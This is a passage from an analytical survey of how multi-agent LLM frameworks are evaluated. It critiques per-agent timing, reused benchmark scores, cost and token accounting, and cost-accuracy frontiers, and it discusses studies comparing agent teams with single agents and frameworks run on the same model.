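The most useful comparison would have been with a single agent that wrote one policy per department, using the same model and list of departments. Without it, the experiment can't show what the other 589 agents added.

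### Counting agents and dividing by them

Both papers report the number of agents in each system and divide the running time by that number. On the policy task, AutoGen ran one agent for 40 seconds, and MegaAgent took 75 times as long. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present MegaAgent's 5 seconds per agent as significantly faster than AutoGen's 40, the best result among its rivals.

Dividing the total time by the number of agents makes systems with more agents look faster. If MegaAgent's Gobang team had included three extra agents that did nothing, its time per agent would have fallen from 114 seconds to 80 without any change to the game or the total time. MetaGPT does better on this measure (80 seconds per agent) than MegaAgent, even though MetaGPT's game failed and MegaAgent's worked. MegaAgent without its monitoring step had the best time per agent in the MegaAgent paper's Gobang results,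 42 seconds, but the game it wrote doesn't end when someone wins.

Users wait for the total time and pay for the total computation, so comparisons should use these figures and include only systems that finish the job. A test of whether parallel work helps should keep the task and the team the same. Wang and colleagues did this when they switched parallelism off. The same number of agents then took 4,505 seconds instead of 800, which is good evidence that working in parallel saves time.

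The number of agents isn't an achievement either, because it resulted partly from MegaAgent's policy prompt, which instructed the leader to recruit additional ministers and create citizens for testing. The version without monitoring used 50 agents and took 667 seconds, and its policies were mostly complete but contained unfinished items. The full version's 540 additional agents may have helped to finish those items, but that is a small improvement for a team nearly twelve times the size.

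Different papers may not count agents in the same way. Kumal and colleagues report two agents for DART on Gobang, although their general design includes a planner, domain experts, a scheduler, an evaluator and a feedback agent. They also report a total time of 160 seconds in one place and 142 in another. Either time would be much shorter than MegaAgent's 800 seconds, but they don't report how many attempts DART had.

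### What demonstrations are good for

One success is enough to show that something is possible. MegaAgent's policy run showed that hundreds of agents could recruit one another, exchange messages and edit shared files for 50 minutes without the system breaking down, which a developer might reasonably have doubted beforehand. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the policies.

Demonstrations also expose failures that a pass rate would hide. CAMEL planned a user interface file and referred to it in its code but never wrote it. In two of AgentVerse's three attempts at Gobang, the evaluator rejected the work ten times in a row, and in the third it accepted code full of placeholders. The evaluator's decisions were therefore a poor indication of whether the program was finished, which helps explain why AgentVerse, the most expensive system in the test, delivered nothing usable.

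Such cases suggest what to measure next. When Wang and colleagues removed MegaAgent's monitoring, the agents didn't notice that the game had no ending. A single run can't show that monitoring prevents such errors, but it is a good reason to test the same change on 50 programs.

### The benchmark table in both papers

The DART paper also compares the six frameworks on HumanEval, MBPP, MATH and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The figures are percentages.

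| Benchmark | MetaGPT | CAMEL | AgentVerse | AutoGen | MegaAgent | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 57.9 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 93.3 | 88.0 |
| MBPP | 81.7 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 81.0 |
| MATH | – | 22.3 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | – | 45.6 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

Kumal and colleagues report that all six systems used GPT-4o at temperature 0, with identical datasets and prompts. All 18 scores for the first five systems match the MegaAgent paper's table to the decimal. Repeated runs of the same agent usually differ by at least a point or two, and solving one more HumanEval problem raises the score by 0.6 points, so new runs would be very unlikely to produce 18 exact matches.

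The Gobang running times for MetaGPT, AgentVerse and MegaAgent are also the same in both papers, and AutoGen's 120 seconds appears in an earlier version of the MegaAgent paper. Running time depends on how busy the model provider's servers are. Wang and colleagues' own breakdown of time by stage gives MetaGPT 1,034 seconds instead of 480.

Wang and colleagues likewise state that every system in their table used GPT-4o. But they say two of MetaGPT's scores are missing because it "was not evaluated" on those benchmarks "in the compared sources", which suggests that at least some figures came from elsewhere. Six of the 14 scores for the four older frameworks match numbers published in 2023, before GPT-4o was released.

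| Score in the shared table | The same number in a 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MBPP: 81.7 | MetaGPT with GPT-4 on HumanEval, without running its code |
| MetaGPT, HumanEval: 82.3 | MetaGPT with GPT-4 on MBPP, without running its code |
| CAMEL, HumanEval: 57.9 | CAMEL-7B, a small fine-tuned model, with 100 attempts per problem |
| AgentVerse, HumanEval: 89.0 | AgentVerse's group of agents with GPT-4 |
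| AutoGen, MATH: 69.5 | AutoGen with GPT-4 on the full MATH test (69.48) |
| AutoGen, HumanEval: 85.9 | MetaGPT with GPT-4 on HumanEval, with its code-running step |

A single matching score can be a coincidence, especially on HumanEval, where a run has only 16 possible scores between 80% and 90%. AutoGen's 85.9 could be a coincidence, although no single run rounds to that score (141 of 164 problems is 86.0%). The two MetaGPT scores are harder to dismiss as coincidence because both match, with the benchmarks swapped.

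CAMEL's 57.9 is the strangest of the six. It is the HumanEval pass@100 of CAMEL-7B, a single model that CAMEL's researchers made by training LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on conversations and solutions from their agents. With one program per problem, CAMEL-7B solved 14.0%. The shared table gives 57.9 as the accuracy of a GPT-4o system with one attempt. That would put two cooperating GPT-4o agents below a single gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 69.4% in the same experiment as CAMEL-7B.

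The other eight scores for the older frameworks have no evident source in the original papers. The AgentVerse paper tests mathematics on MGSM, a different benchmark, and none of the six applications that Wu and colleagues built with AutoGen used MBPP, HumanEval or GSM8K. Wang and colleagues may have measured these scores themselves, or other researchers may have done so later. The matches alone don't show how any of the scores were obtained.

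### What the matches do to the comparison

If the MetaGPT scores come from the 2023 paper, they are for a version without its code-running step. With that step, MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, which would reduce DART's lead on HumanEval from 5.7 points to 2.1 and increase its deficit on MBPP from 0.7 points to 6.7. Even the corrected comparison couldn't show which workflow is better, because the base models would still differ.

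Copying a single score from a paper also omits the results that put it in context. The AgentVerse paper reports 89.0% on HumanEval for the group and 87.2% for the same system with a single agent making the decisions. The group solved three more problems out of 164, and that difference is far more informative about teamwork than the gap between AgentVerse's score and those of MetaGPT or CAMEL.

DART's 88.0% on HumanEval can't be the result of one run on all 164 problems, since 144 correct answers give 87.8% and 145 give 88.4%. It could be an average over several runs or the score on a subset, but Kumal and colleagues don't specify. If DART ran on a subset, its scores are less precise than they look and not strictly comparable with the others.

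Reusing a published score is often reasonable, because it saves money and a system's developers probably configured it better than a rival would. But readers need to know where the score came from, which model and version of the system were used, and how many attempts were allowed. Any of these details would have made the CAMEL figure easy to question. Without them, later papers can repeat an error, and each repetition can make it look more reliable.

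Neither paper's benchmark table includes GPT-4o alone, which would have been the cheapest baseline to run. GPT-4 alone had already reached 88.4% on HumanEval in 2023, slightly more than DART scored with a newer model. Kumal and colleagues conclude that DART's coordination and blockchain governance don't compromise its ability to solve problems, but testing that claim requires a comparison with GPT-4o alone.

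## Counting tokens, money and time

A single model can answer a problem in one call, while a multi-agent system may make dozens. A fair comparison has to report each system's resource use as well as its score. Published comparisons measure resource use in several ways, and a system can look efficient by one measure and wasteful by another.

### What each count includes

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and most providers charge by the token. *Input tokens* are those sent to the model on each call. *Output tokens* are those it generates, and they usually cost more. *Cached tokens* are input tokens that the provider processed for an earlier call and can reuse at a discount. *Calls* are easier to count than tokens, but the count is less informative because one call may have 500 input tokens and another 200,000.

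*Money per task* is the total price of all the tokens used, with each kind counted at its own rate. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* calculates it this way and includes any charge for storing text in the cache. The figure leaves out infrastructure, engineering and supervision, as well as the subscriptions that many users pay for instead. It also goes out of date when prices change. In April 2024, a million input tokens cost $30 with the previous year's GPT-4 and $10 with the newest version. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends publishing token counts alongside the figure.

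*Money per solved task* is the total spent, including on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks solved. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent $178.20 on GAIA's 165 validation questions and got 74.5% right. That is $1.08 per question and $1.45 per correct answer. With Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting, the same agent cost $4.98 per correct answer.

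A reported cost per successful task may not include the cost of failed runs. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* lists a median of $3.47 per task for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but a median of only $0.12 per *successful* task, even though Codex passed two thirds of its trials. The lower figure is presumably the median of the successful runs alone. If so, it understates what a buyer would need to budget for each solved task.

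*Elapsed time* runs from the request to the finished result. *Summed time* adds up the durations of all the model calls, even those that run simultaneously. Suppose a lead agent spends 3 minutes dividing a job, four subagents work in parallel for 10 minutes each, and the lead spends 5 minutes assembling the parts. The elapsed time is 18 minutes and the summed time is 48. Kapoor and colleagues report summed time, which works for agents that make one call after another but hides the main benefit of working in parallel. Artificial Analysis reports elapsed time, excluding the time needed to start the test environment and grade the result.

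### Why long conversations cost so much

A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent has to send it the whole conversation each time. Suppose the request and every reply are 1,000 tokens long. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second reads 2,000, and the tenth reads 10,000. For $T$ calls and messages of $m$ tokens,

$$\text{input tokens} = m(1+2+\dots+T) = \frac{m\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a conversation starts with a 1,000-token prompt and each call rereads all of it and adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls read 55,000 tokens to write 10,000. The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, which makes a shared conversation between many agents expensive.

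| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ten replies | 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| Five agents, ten replies each, separate conversations | 50 | 50,000 | 275,000 |
| Five agents, ten replies each, one shared conversation | 50 | 50,000 | 1,275,000 |
| The same, with a manager that reads everything before choosing each speaker | 100 | just over 50,000 | 2,550,000 |

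At $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, the single agent costs $0.85 and the shared conversation without a manager costs $14.25. The team costs about 17 times as much but writes only five times as much text. ChatDev limits this extra cost by passing on only agreed solutions, and MetaGPT does so by passing on only the documents a role needs.

Caching reduces the bill considerably, because most of each call's input repeats earlier text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them is free, the single agent would cost about $0.45 and the shared conversation as little as $3.20. The team would probably save less in practice, because caches usually match text from the start of the input, so agents with different system prompts can't fully share one.

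A subagent can also save tokens. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens of web pages and then makes 20 more calls, it resends the pages with each call, which adds a million input tokens. If a subagent reads the pages and returns a 1,000-token summary, the main agent's 20 calls add only 20,000. The saving depends on the summary containing everything the main agent needs.

Multi-agent systems still tend to use far more tokens overall than single agents. Anthropic reported in June 2025, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, though the two probably did different kinds of work.

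### The accuracy and cost frontier

A chart can show each system as a point, with its cost on one axis and its accuracy on the other. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A developer with a fixed budget only has to consider the systems on the frontier.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used such a chart to question the progress that agent papers were reporting on HumanEval. They reran three published agents. LDB runs the generated code and debugs it, Reflexion has the model reflect on why its code failed before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. For comparison, they built three very simple systems that use the example tests included in each problem's description:

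- *Retry* calls the model again, up to five times in total, if its program fails an example test.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually increases the model's randomness, so that later attempts differ more.
- *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

They ran every system five times. The costs are for all 164 problems.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
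|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. The best LDB version cost 2.6 times as much as warming, and their scores differed by no more than the variation between runs. Retrying cost only 30% more than calling GPT-4 once, because most problems passed on the first attempt.

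Kapoor and colleagues also allow for mixtures of systems. A developer could send a random 24% of the problems to escalation and the rest to warming. This would cost $1.93, the same as calling GPT-4 once per problem, and should score about 91.2% instead of 89.6%. A single GPT-4 call therefore isn't on their frontier, even though no individual system in the table beats it on both cost and accuracy.

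Ranking by cost per solved task would give a very different order. GPT-3.5 cost about $0.0004 per solved problem and warming about $0.016, roughly 39 times as much. But GPT-3.5 left 43 problems unsolved and warming only 11, and someone has to find and fix those failures.

Kapoor and colleagues' strongest argument for reporting cost is that agents can raise their accuracy just by retrying, so a higher score alone doesn't show that planning or reflection helped. Even researchers who don't care about money therefore need to compare their agent with a simpler baseline that costs about the same. Comparisons at equal token counts have the same purpose.

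Kapoor and colleagues' result is limited because retrying worked so well thanks to the example tests that come with HumanEval's problems, and a request for a snake game has no such tests. They leave open whether debugging and reflection help on harder programming tasks. More recently, *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on ten benchmarks. Five of the six scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent and offered more expensive trade-offs between accuracy and cost.

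Cost per task also leaves out the one-time cost of designing a system. Kapoor and colleagues ran an automatic search for shorter prompts for a program that finds Wikipedia articles to answer a question. With GPT-3.5, the search cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A developer who expects to run 100 tasks could therefore sensibly choose a different system from one who expects to run a million.

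### Vals AI's test of teams

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests more directly what a team adds with current models. The company had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 complete web applications from product specifications. Each model worked alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. In a team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Both leads had the same short instruction to divide the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results.

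Browser agents tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. A web application divides into a database, an interface and the code that connects them, so the task should suit a team of agents. The tests also catch faults where those parts meet.

| Model and effort | Score: alone | Score: team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per app: alone | Cost per app: team |
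|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 | $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

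The other three results don't rule out an effect of using teams. Sol's medium-effort team and Opus's maximum-effort team each had about a third fewer failures than the corresponding single agent. But the single Opus agent already passed 89.8% of the tests, so a third fewer failures is a gain of only 3.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 50 applications.

Dividing the extra cost by the extra points gives the price of one point. For Sol's medium-effort team it is

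$$\frac{\$3.07-\$1.22}{84.9-77.6}\approx \$0.25$$

Running a single Sol agent at maximum effort costs $0.32 per point, but gains 11.4 points instead of 7.3. These prices are too close to rank, because the interval for the team's gain alone is consistent with $0.15 to $0.80 per point. At maximum effort, Sol's team cost about $2.70 per point and Opus's about $29, and neither gain was statistically significant. Even if Opus's true gain were at the top of its interval, each point would cost nearly $12.

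Changing the model was better value than adding a team. A single Opus agent at medium effort cost $1.01 more per application than Sol's medium-effort team and scored 6.6 points higher. It also scored higher and cost less than both of Sol's maximum-effort setups. Only four of the eight setups are on the cost-score frontier: Sol's single agent and team at medium effort, Opus's single agent at medium effort, and Opus's team at maximum effort.

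If applications can be split between agents, Sol's team is no longer the best option at its cost. Giving 35% of the applications to the single Sol agent and the rest to the single Opus agent, both at medium effort, would cost the same $3.07 and score about 86.6%, compared with 84.9% for the team.

Cached input is billed at a discount, but it still made up most of the teams' extra cost because each subagent keeps resending the specification and its own working state. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

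Vals AI ran each setup only once. With 50 applications per setup, that is much less of a weakness than it was in the Gobang test, but the result is still specific to one benchmark. A second run of all eight setups would have cost about $8,800: $6,100 for Opus's maximum-effort team and about $2,700 for the other seven. The models also ran in different agent software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Agenten-Teams*), so differences between Sol and Opus may come partly from that software.

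### Why only one model's teams saved time

Sol's teams finished sooner than its single agents, while Opus's teams took longer.

| Median minutes per app | Alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 74.7 | 174.1 |

Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote a shared contract for how the parts would fit together first, then launched builders and testers in successive groups.

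Each wave of parallel subagents takes as long as its slowest member. If four builders need 10, 10, 12 and 15 minutes, the testers can't start for 15 minutes, and any repairs have to wait for the slowest tester. Three such waves would take 45 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes a single agent needs for the whole job. Adding more subagents to each wave would save time only if it shortened the slowest part.

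The extra checking may have improved Opus's applications, since its maximum-effort team had the highest score in the test. But the difference from the single agent wasn't significant, and one of these teams ran out of time while verifying its work.

Some users will care more about the time Sol saves than about its gain in score. At maximum effort, the team saved 10.8 minutes per application for $3.72, or about $0.34 a minute. That is worth paying when a developer is waiting for the result, but not when the job runs overnight.

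### What leaderboards with costs show

Several leaderboards now report cost next to accuracy. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers nine benchmarks, and agents with similar scores on the same benchmark can differ widely in cost. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 with a tool-calling agent and o4-mini in a "zero-shot" program both scored 9.2%, but the first cost $111.11 and the second $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as one using GPT-5 and scored 2.3 points lower.

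The 2025 paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, and that on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. The project also ran an agent program with 15 different models, and none of those runs reached the frontier, according to Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research* page.

Whether efficiency is measured in tokens or dollars also changes which systems look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the paper's token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on its dollar frontier in only one, because its tokens are expensive. Someone studying workflows with one model can reasonably count tokens, but a buyer choosing between models needs the price.

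The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to this leaderboard, and the leading entries use models from 2025, so its exact prices are out of date. Newer leaderboards also report cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against performance in unfamiliar interactive environments. Arena used more than 1.7 million user sessions to identify what people delegate to agents and what those tasks cost.

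Runta tested all 12 configurations with the same model, Kimi K3, so its results are especially useful for separating the software's cost from the model's. Claude Code and a configuration called DSH Creator both passed 63.3% of their trials, but the median cost per task was $18.34 for Claude Code and $3.28 for DSH Creator. Caching may explain part of the gap, since Claude Code had the lowest share of cached input on successful tasks, 68%, compared with 84% for DSH Creator. Pass rates ranged from 50% to 66.7%, but with only 30 trials per configuration, they are too imprecise to rank most of the configurations. Runta also sells the infrastructure it used for the test.

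Most of these leaderboards compare models and agent programs but don't run the same model both alone and as a team. They can show that a system is overpriced, but Vals AI's paired design is much better for finding out whether using multiple agents is the reason.

### When to merge subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to consider merging their subagents into one agent. Anthropic's staff often see companies give each department or type of problem its own subagent and add a coordinator, until the system resembles the company's organisation chart. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and often cost less and ran faster.

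The recommended agent at first sees only short descriptions of its instructions and tools, and loads the full text when needed. This keeps the conversation shorter without dividing the work. It also reduces handoffs, where Anthropic warns that details often get lost.

Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse because its conversation has become too long.
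- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh conversation that nobody needs afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the rest of the advice, which is about testing the change. Developers should start with about ten example tasks whose correct results they know. They should first merge subagents that wait for one another, use the same data or often run together. It helps to merge one at a time, run each task more than once and check which individual tasks now fail. In one of Anthropic's examples, a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

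Ten tasks are enough to catch a merge that breaks something outright, but far too few to detect a loss of a few points. One of Anthropic's examples shows why small losses matter. Before a merge, a shipping specialist looked up the delivery date when a customer asked about it. Afterward, the customer-support agent was faster but answered the question without looking the date up. An average score over many tasks could easily hide that mistake.

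Anthropic's evidence is fairly weak because the article doesn't name the companies, and the claim that merging made an agent about twice as fast comes from a single customer. The article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools, but Anthropic sells tokens, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of using fewer. The advice fits Vals AI's result for Opus at medium effort, where the single agent scored about the same as the team at less than half the cost. It fits the result for Sol at medium effort less well, because the team scored higher than the single agent and finished slightly sooner.

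## Comparing frameworks on the same model

The basic control when comparing frameworks is to run them all on the same base model. Many other settings can still differ, and some of them change scores as much as the choice of framework does.

### What "same model" leaves free

In October 2026, Dilmegani's *Top 13 Open-Source Agentic AI Frameworks* tested 13 frameworks with one agent each, so the test did not involve agents working together. Every agent used Claude Haiku 5.5 with the same instructions and Python functions, and answered each of five questions about a telecoms company's customers 100 times. The frameworks still behaved differently in many ways.

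| Setting | Differences in the test |
|---|---|
| Default prompts | smolagents put the instructions inside its own template of 6,780 characters, while most others sent them unchanged |
| Tool descriptions | The first request averaged 1,917 tokens in Agno and 2,754 in AutoGen, mostly because they describe the same functions at different lengths |
| Memory | Two frameworks have no built-in memory that lasts from one task to the next |
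| Order of tool calls | Three frameworks ran tools one after another, and ten ran them at once |
| Retry and step limits | AutoGen's agent stops after one round of tool calls by default |
| Answer format | smolagents almost always returned a plain answer, while the others wrapped 17% to 41% of answers in a code block |
| Software version | CrewAI took about twice as long as three rivals in February and about the same time in October, when the model had changed too |
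| Setup effort | Dilmegani raised AutoGen's limit by hand but left the order of tool calls at each default |

The order in which a framework ran tool calls sometimes changed the answer. In one task, the agent had to select customers with less than a year of tenure, keep those who pay over $70 a month, and calculate what share of them had left. The model often requested the tool calls for all three steps in one reply. Agno, CAMEL and Google ADK ran them in order, so the calculation covered the right 592 customers. In the other ten frameworks, the calculation could start before the second filter finished and cover 1,483 customers.

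This caused 10 of the 13 failures in 6,500 runs. Much more often, the model detected that something was wrong and repeated steps, as it did in 59% of Microsoft Agent Framework's runs on this task. These runs usually produced the right answer but cost more. On the simplest task, loading the data and calculating one rate, the three frameworks that ran tools in order cost $0.48 to $0.64 per 1,000 runs, and the others cost $0.74 to $1.05.

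Which default is better depends on the tools. Running tools concurrently saves time when they are slow and independent, such as several web requests, but these tools finished in milliseconds and shared data. Strands Agents runs tools concurrently by default, according to its documentation, while OpenHands' *Parallel Tool Execution* describes a sequential default and warns about tools that share state. The phrase "default settings" is also ambiguous here, because Agno and CAMEL also run tools concurrently if the developer calls their asynchronous functions.

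### Delay, memory, planning and coordination

*Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, February 2026) reports a broader test that varies one part of the software at a time. It divides frameworks into three classes. In *graph-based* frameworks such as LangGraph, the developer defines the permitted steps and connections in advance. *Role-based* frameworks, including AutoGen and CrewAI, give agents written roles and let them delegate and report. In *simulation-style* frameworks, represented by DeepMind's Concordia, agents act in a shared world that a "Game Master" describes and updates.

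The model, task and scoring stay the same within each experiment, except that the planning experiment was repeated with seven models. The headline results are very large but come from quite different kinds of comparison.

| Measure | Best | Worst | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, compared with calling the model directly | 1.3 times | 117 times | The framework |
| Memory score | 23.8% | 6.1% | The framework and how much history it could use |
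| Change in accuracy from adding a plan | about +15 points | about −30 points | The form of the plan, and the model |
| Success at coordination | over 90% | under 30% | Which agents could exchange messages |

The 117-fold delay occurred when Concordia answered "What is 2+2?". Its Game Master placed the agent in a dimly lit room with the question on a sheet of paper, the agent leaned forward to study it, and the Game Master narrated the result. This makes Concordia a poor choice for arithmetic, but it was built to simulate social situations. The graph-based and role-based frameworks added much less delay. On Dilmegani's longer tasks, the frameworks' own code took less than 2% of the time.

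The memory result depends heavily on how much earlier conversation OpenAI's agent toolkit could use. With only 50 tokens, it had the lowest score, 6.1%, but with 8,192 tokens it scored 20.6%. That difference is most of the gap between the worst system and the best, which was LangGraph searching its stored text for relevant passages. Agno scored 12.5%, but Orogat and colleagues left off a feature that lets it summarise its memories, because other frameworks lacked it.

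To test planning, Orogat and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed a plan, written either in CrewAI's strict format or in free text. The strict format lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on 100 MATH problems from 86% to 60%. They mainly blame plans that break the format, which the software then can't read. This fits the small open models, but GPT-4.1 had no formatting failures, so its drop must have had another cause. Their advice to let models plan freely isn't well supported either. Free-text plans lowered accuracy in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, although some of the drops were tiny. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.2% to 78.2% with a free-text plan, slightly lower than with the strict one.

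They also tested whether calling an agent a "data scientist" or an "engineer" helps it write programs that make predictions from data. The job titles made almost no difference. Detailed instructions on how to clean the data and choose a model helped a great deal, raising the F1 score on one dataset from 37 to 67. A single agent could follow those instructions too.

In the coordination experiment, up to 100 agents tried to solve shared problems, such as agreeing on one value, while exchanging messages only with their neighbours in a network. Orogat and colleagues built the networks to imitate pipelines, hierarchies and central control, but didn't run any of the frameworks' own communication systems. Agents reliably reached agreement only when every agent could message every other, and then took three rounds. The results are useful evidence about which agents should communicate with each other,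 but not about whether AutoGen coordinates worse than LangGraph, because developers can arrange agents in several ways in both.

The benchmark also includes a tool-use test, but Orogat and colleagues report no scores from it because, they say, current frameworks leave tool use to the model. The model chooses the tools, but the way a framework runs those tools can still change the result, as it did in the other test with the 1,483 customers.

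### Building the same team four times

A stricter control is to build the same team in every framework. *Auto-SLURP* (Shen and Shen, 2025) does this with a personal assistant that handles requests such as "could you please email john saying i'm on leave". A manager agent delegates the work. An intent agent identifies the action (here, sending an email) and its details (the recipient and the message). Other agents put times and places into a standard format, choose the right web address from a list and send the command to it. Simulated servers for 23 kinds of service carry out the commands, some using real services for news or weather. A request counts as completed only if the whole chain works.

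All four frameworks used GPT-4 with the same roles, tools and agent prompts, on 100 test requests.

| | CAMEL | LangGraph | AutoGen | AgentLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 21% | 32% | 44% | 46% |
| Cost per request | $0.52 | $0.14 | $0.80 | $0.55 |
| Failures involving the intent agent | 54% | 34% | 68% | 69% |
| Failures involving the choice of address | 14% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
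| Failures involving the manager | 9% | 53% | 13% | – |
| Failures involving the tool call itself | 18% | – | – | – |

AutoGen and AgentLite differ by two requests out of 100, too few to rank one above the other. AgentLite's 25-point lead over CAMEL is much more reliable, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 38 points.

The failure counts help explain LangGraph's result. Its manager received the system prompt and all the other agents' results in one list, while AutoGen kept the manager's prompt separate from the workers' prompts. Shen and Shen think this difference made delegation clearer in AutoGen and explains why LangGraph was so cheap. AutoGen's manager was involved in far fewer failures than LangGraph's. But LangGraph lets developers decide what passes from one step to the next, so they could probably build AutoGen's arrangement in it. The 32% score therefore applies to one way of using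 LangGraph. Similarly, AgentLite's agents reason before they act, but a developer could request this in the other frameworks' prompts.

In three of the four frameworks, the intent agent was the most common source of failure. Shen and Shen therefore tried Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as the intent agent in AutoGen. AutoGen completed 40% of requests before they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training examples, and 62% after. This 22-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst frameworks.

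Shen and Shen adjusted the prompts during setup, but they don't report how much work went into each framework. They also tried AgentVerse and AutoAgents but left them out because they didn't fit the scenario or lacked the information needed to build it. The comparison therefore covers only frameworks that could support this team.

### How little 34 tasks can show

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) compares MetaGPT, AutoGen and TaskWeaver, each using its own workflow. TaskWeaver plans a job, writes code for each step and runs it. The tasks involve collecting data from web pages, analysing data and handling files, and an answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the answer key.

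They report percentages, but with so few tasks it is clearer to convert them to counts. These are the tasks solved with GPT-4o:

| | Web pages (12) | Data analysis (18) | Files (4) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 2 | 12 | 3 | 17 (50.00%) |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 10 | 2 | 16 (47.06%) |
| AutoGen | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 (38.24%) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the frameworks have different specialities, with MetaGPT best at web pages and TaskWeaver best at files. MetaGPT leads its category by two tasks and TaskWeaver by one.

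Overall, MetaGPT solved 8.8 percentage points more than AutoGen. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be

$$0.088 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.471\times0.529}{34}+\frac{0.382\times0.618}{34}} \approx 0.088 \pm 0.234$$

or about −15 to +32 points. AutoGen could be much worse than MetaGPT on tasks like these, or clearly better. Even if the percentages stayed the same, it would take about 240 tasks for this interval to exclude zero.

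The samples aren't really independent, because both frameworks attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one framework solved and the other didn't. MetaGPT's 16 to 13 lead would be strongest evidence if it solved every task AutoGen solved plus three more. Even then, all three differences would favour the same framework by chance a quarter of the time ($2\times0.5^3=0.25$), and any other pattern that gives the same scores is weaker evidence. With GPT-4o mini, the two frameworks tied at 17 tasks each.

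The logs are more informative than the ranking. Three of the researchers read the logs of all 104 failed runs, across both models. In one run, the planner stopped to ask the user whether to use linear analysis, although the task had already specified it and no user was there to reply. Other agents returned a sentence when the answer key was a number. Adding a line to the prompt might fix either problem.

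The limit on iterations also affects scores. TaskWeaver solved nothing in its first two iterations, improved rapidly between the third and the tenth, and gained little after that. It had the highest score in this test, but would have scored 0% if every framework had been stopped after two iterations.

### Six teams against a matched single agent

These studies compare frameworks only with one another, so they don't show whether a team was worth building. BenchAgent, the evaluation software behind Lin's comparison, adds a single agent as a baseline. Every system uses GPT-4.1 and the same tools, answer format, scorer and logging. The ten benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, search and following instructions, with 30 to 400 questions from each.

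The six teams work in different ways:

- *EvoAgent* starts with three prompts for each question, combines and rewrites them to make more, and merges five of the resulting answers.
- *LLM-Debate* has two agents discuss the question for three rounds, after which a third writes the answer.
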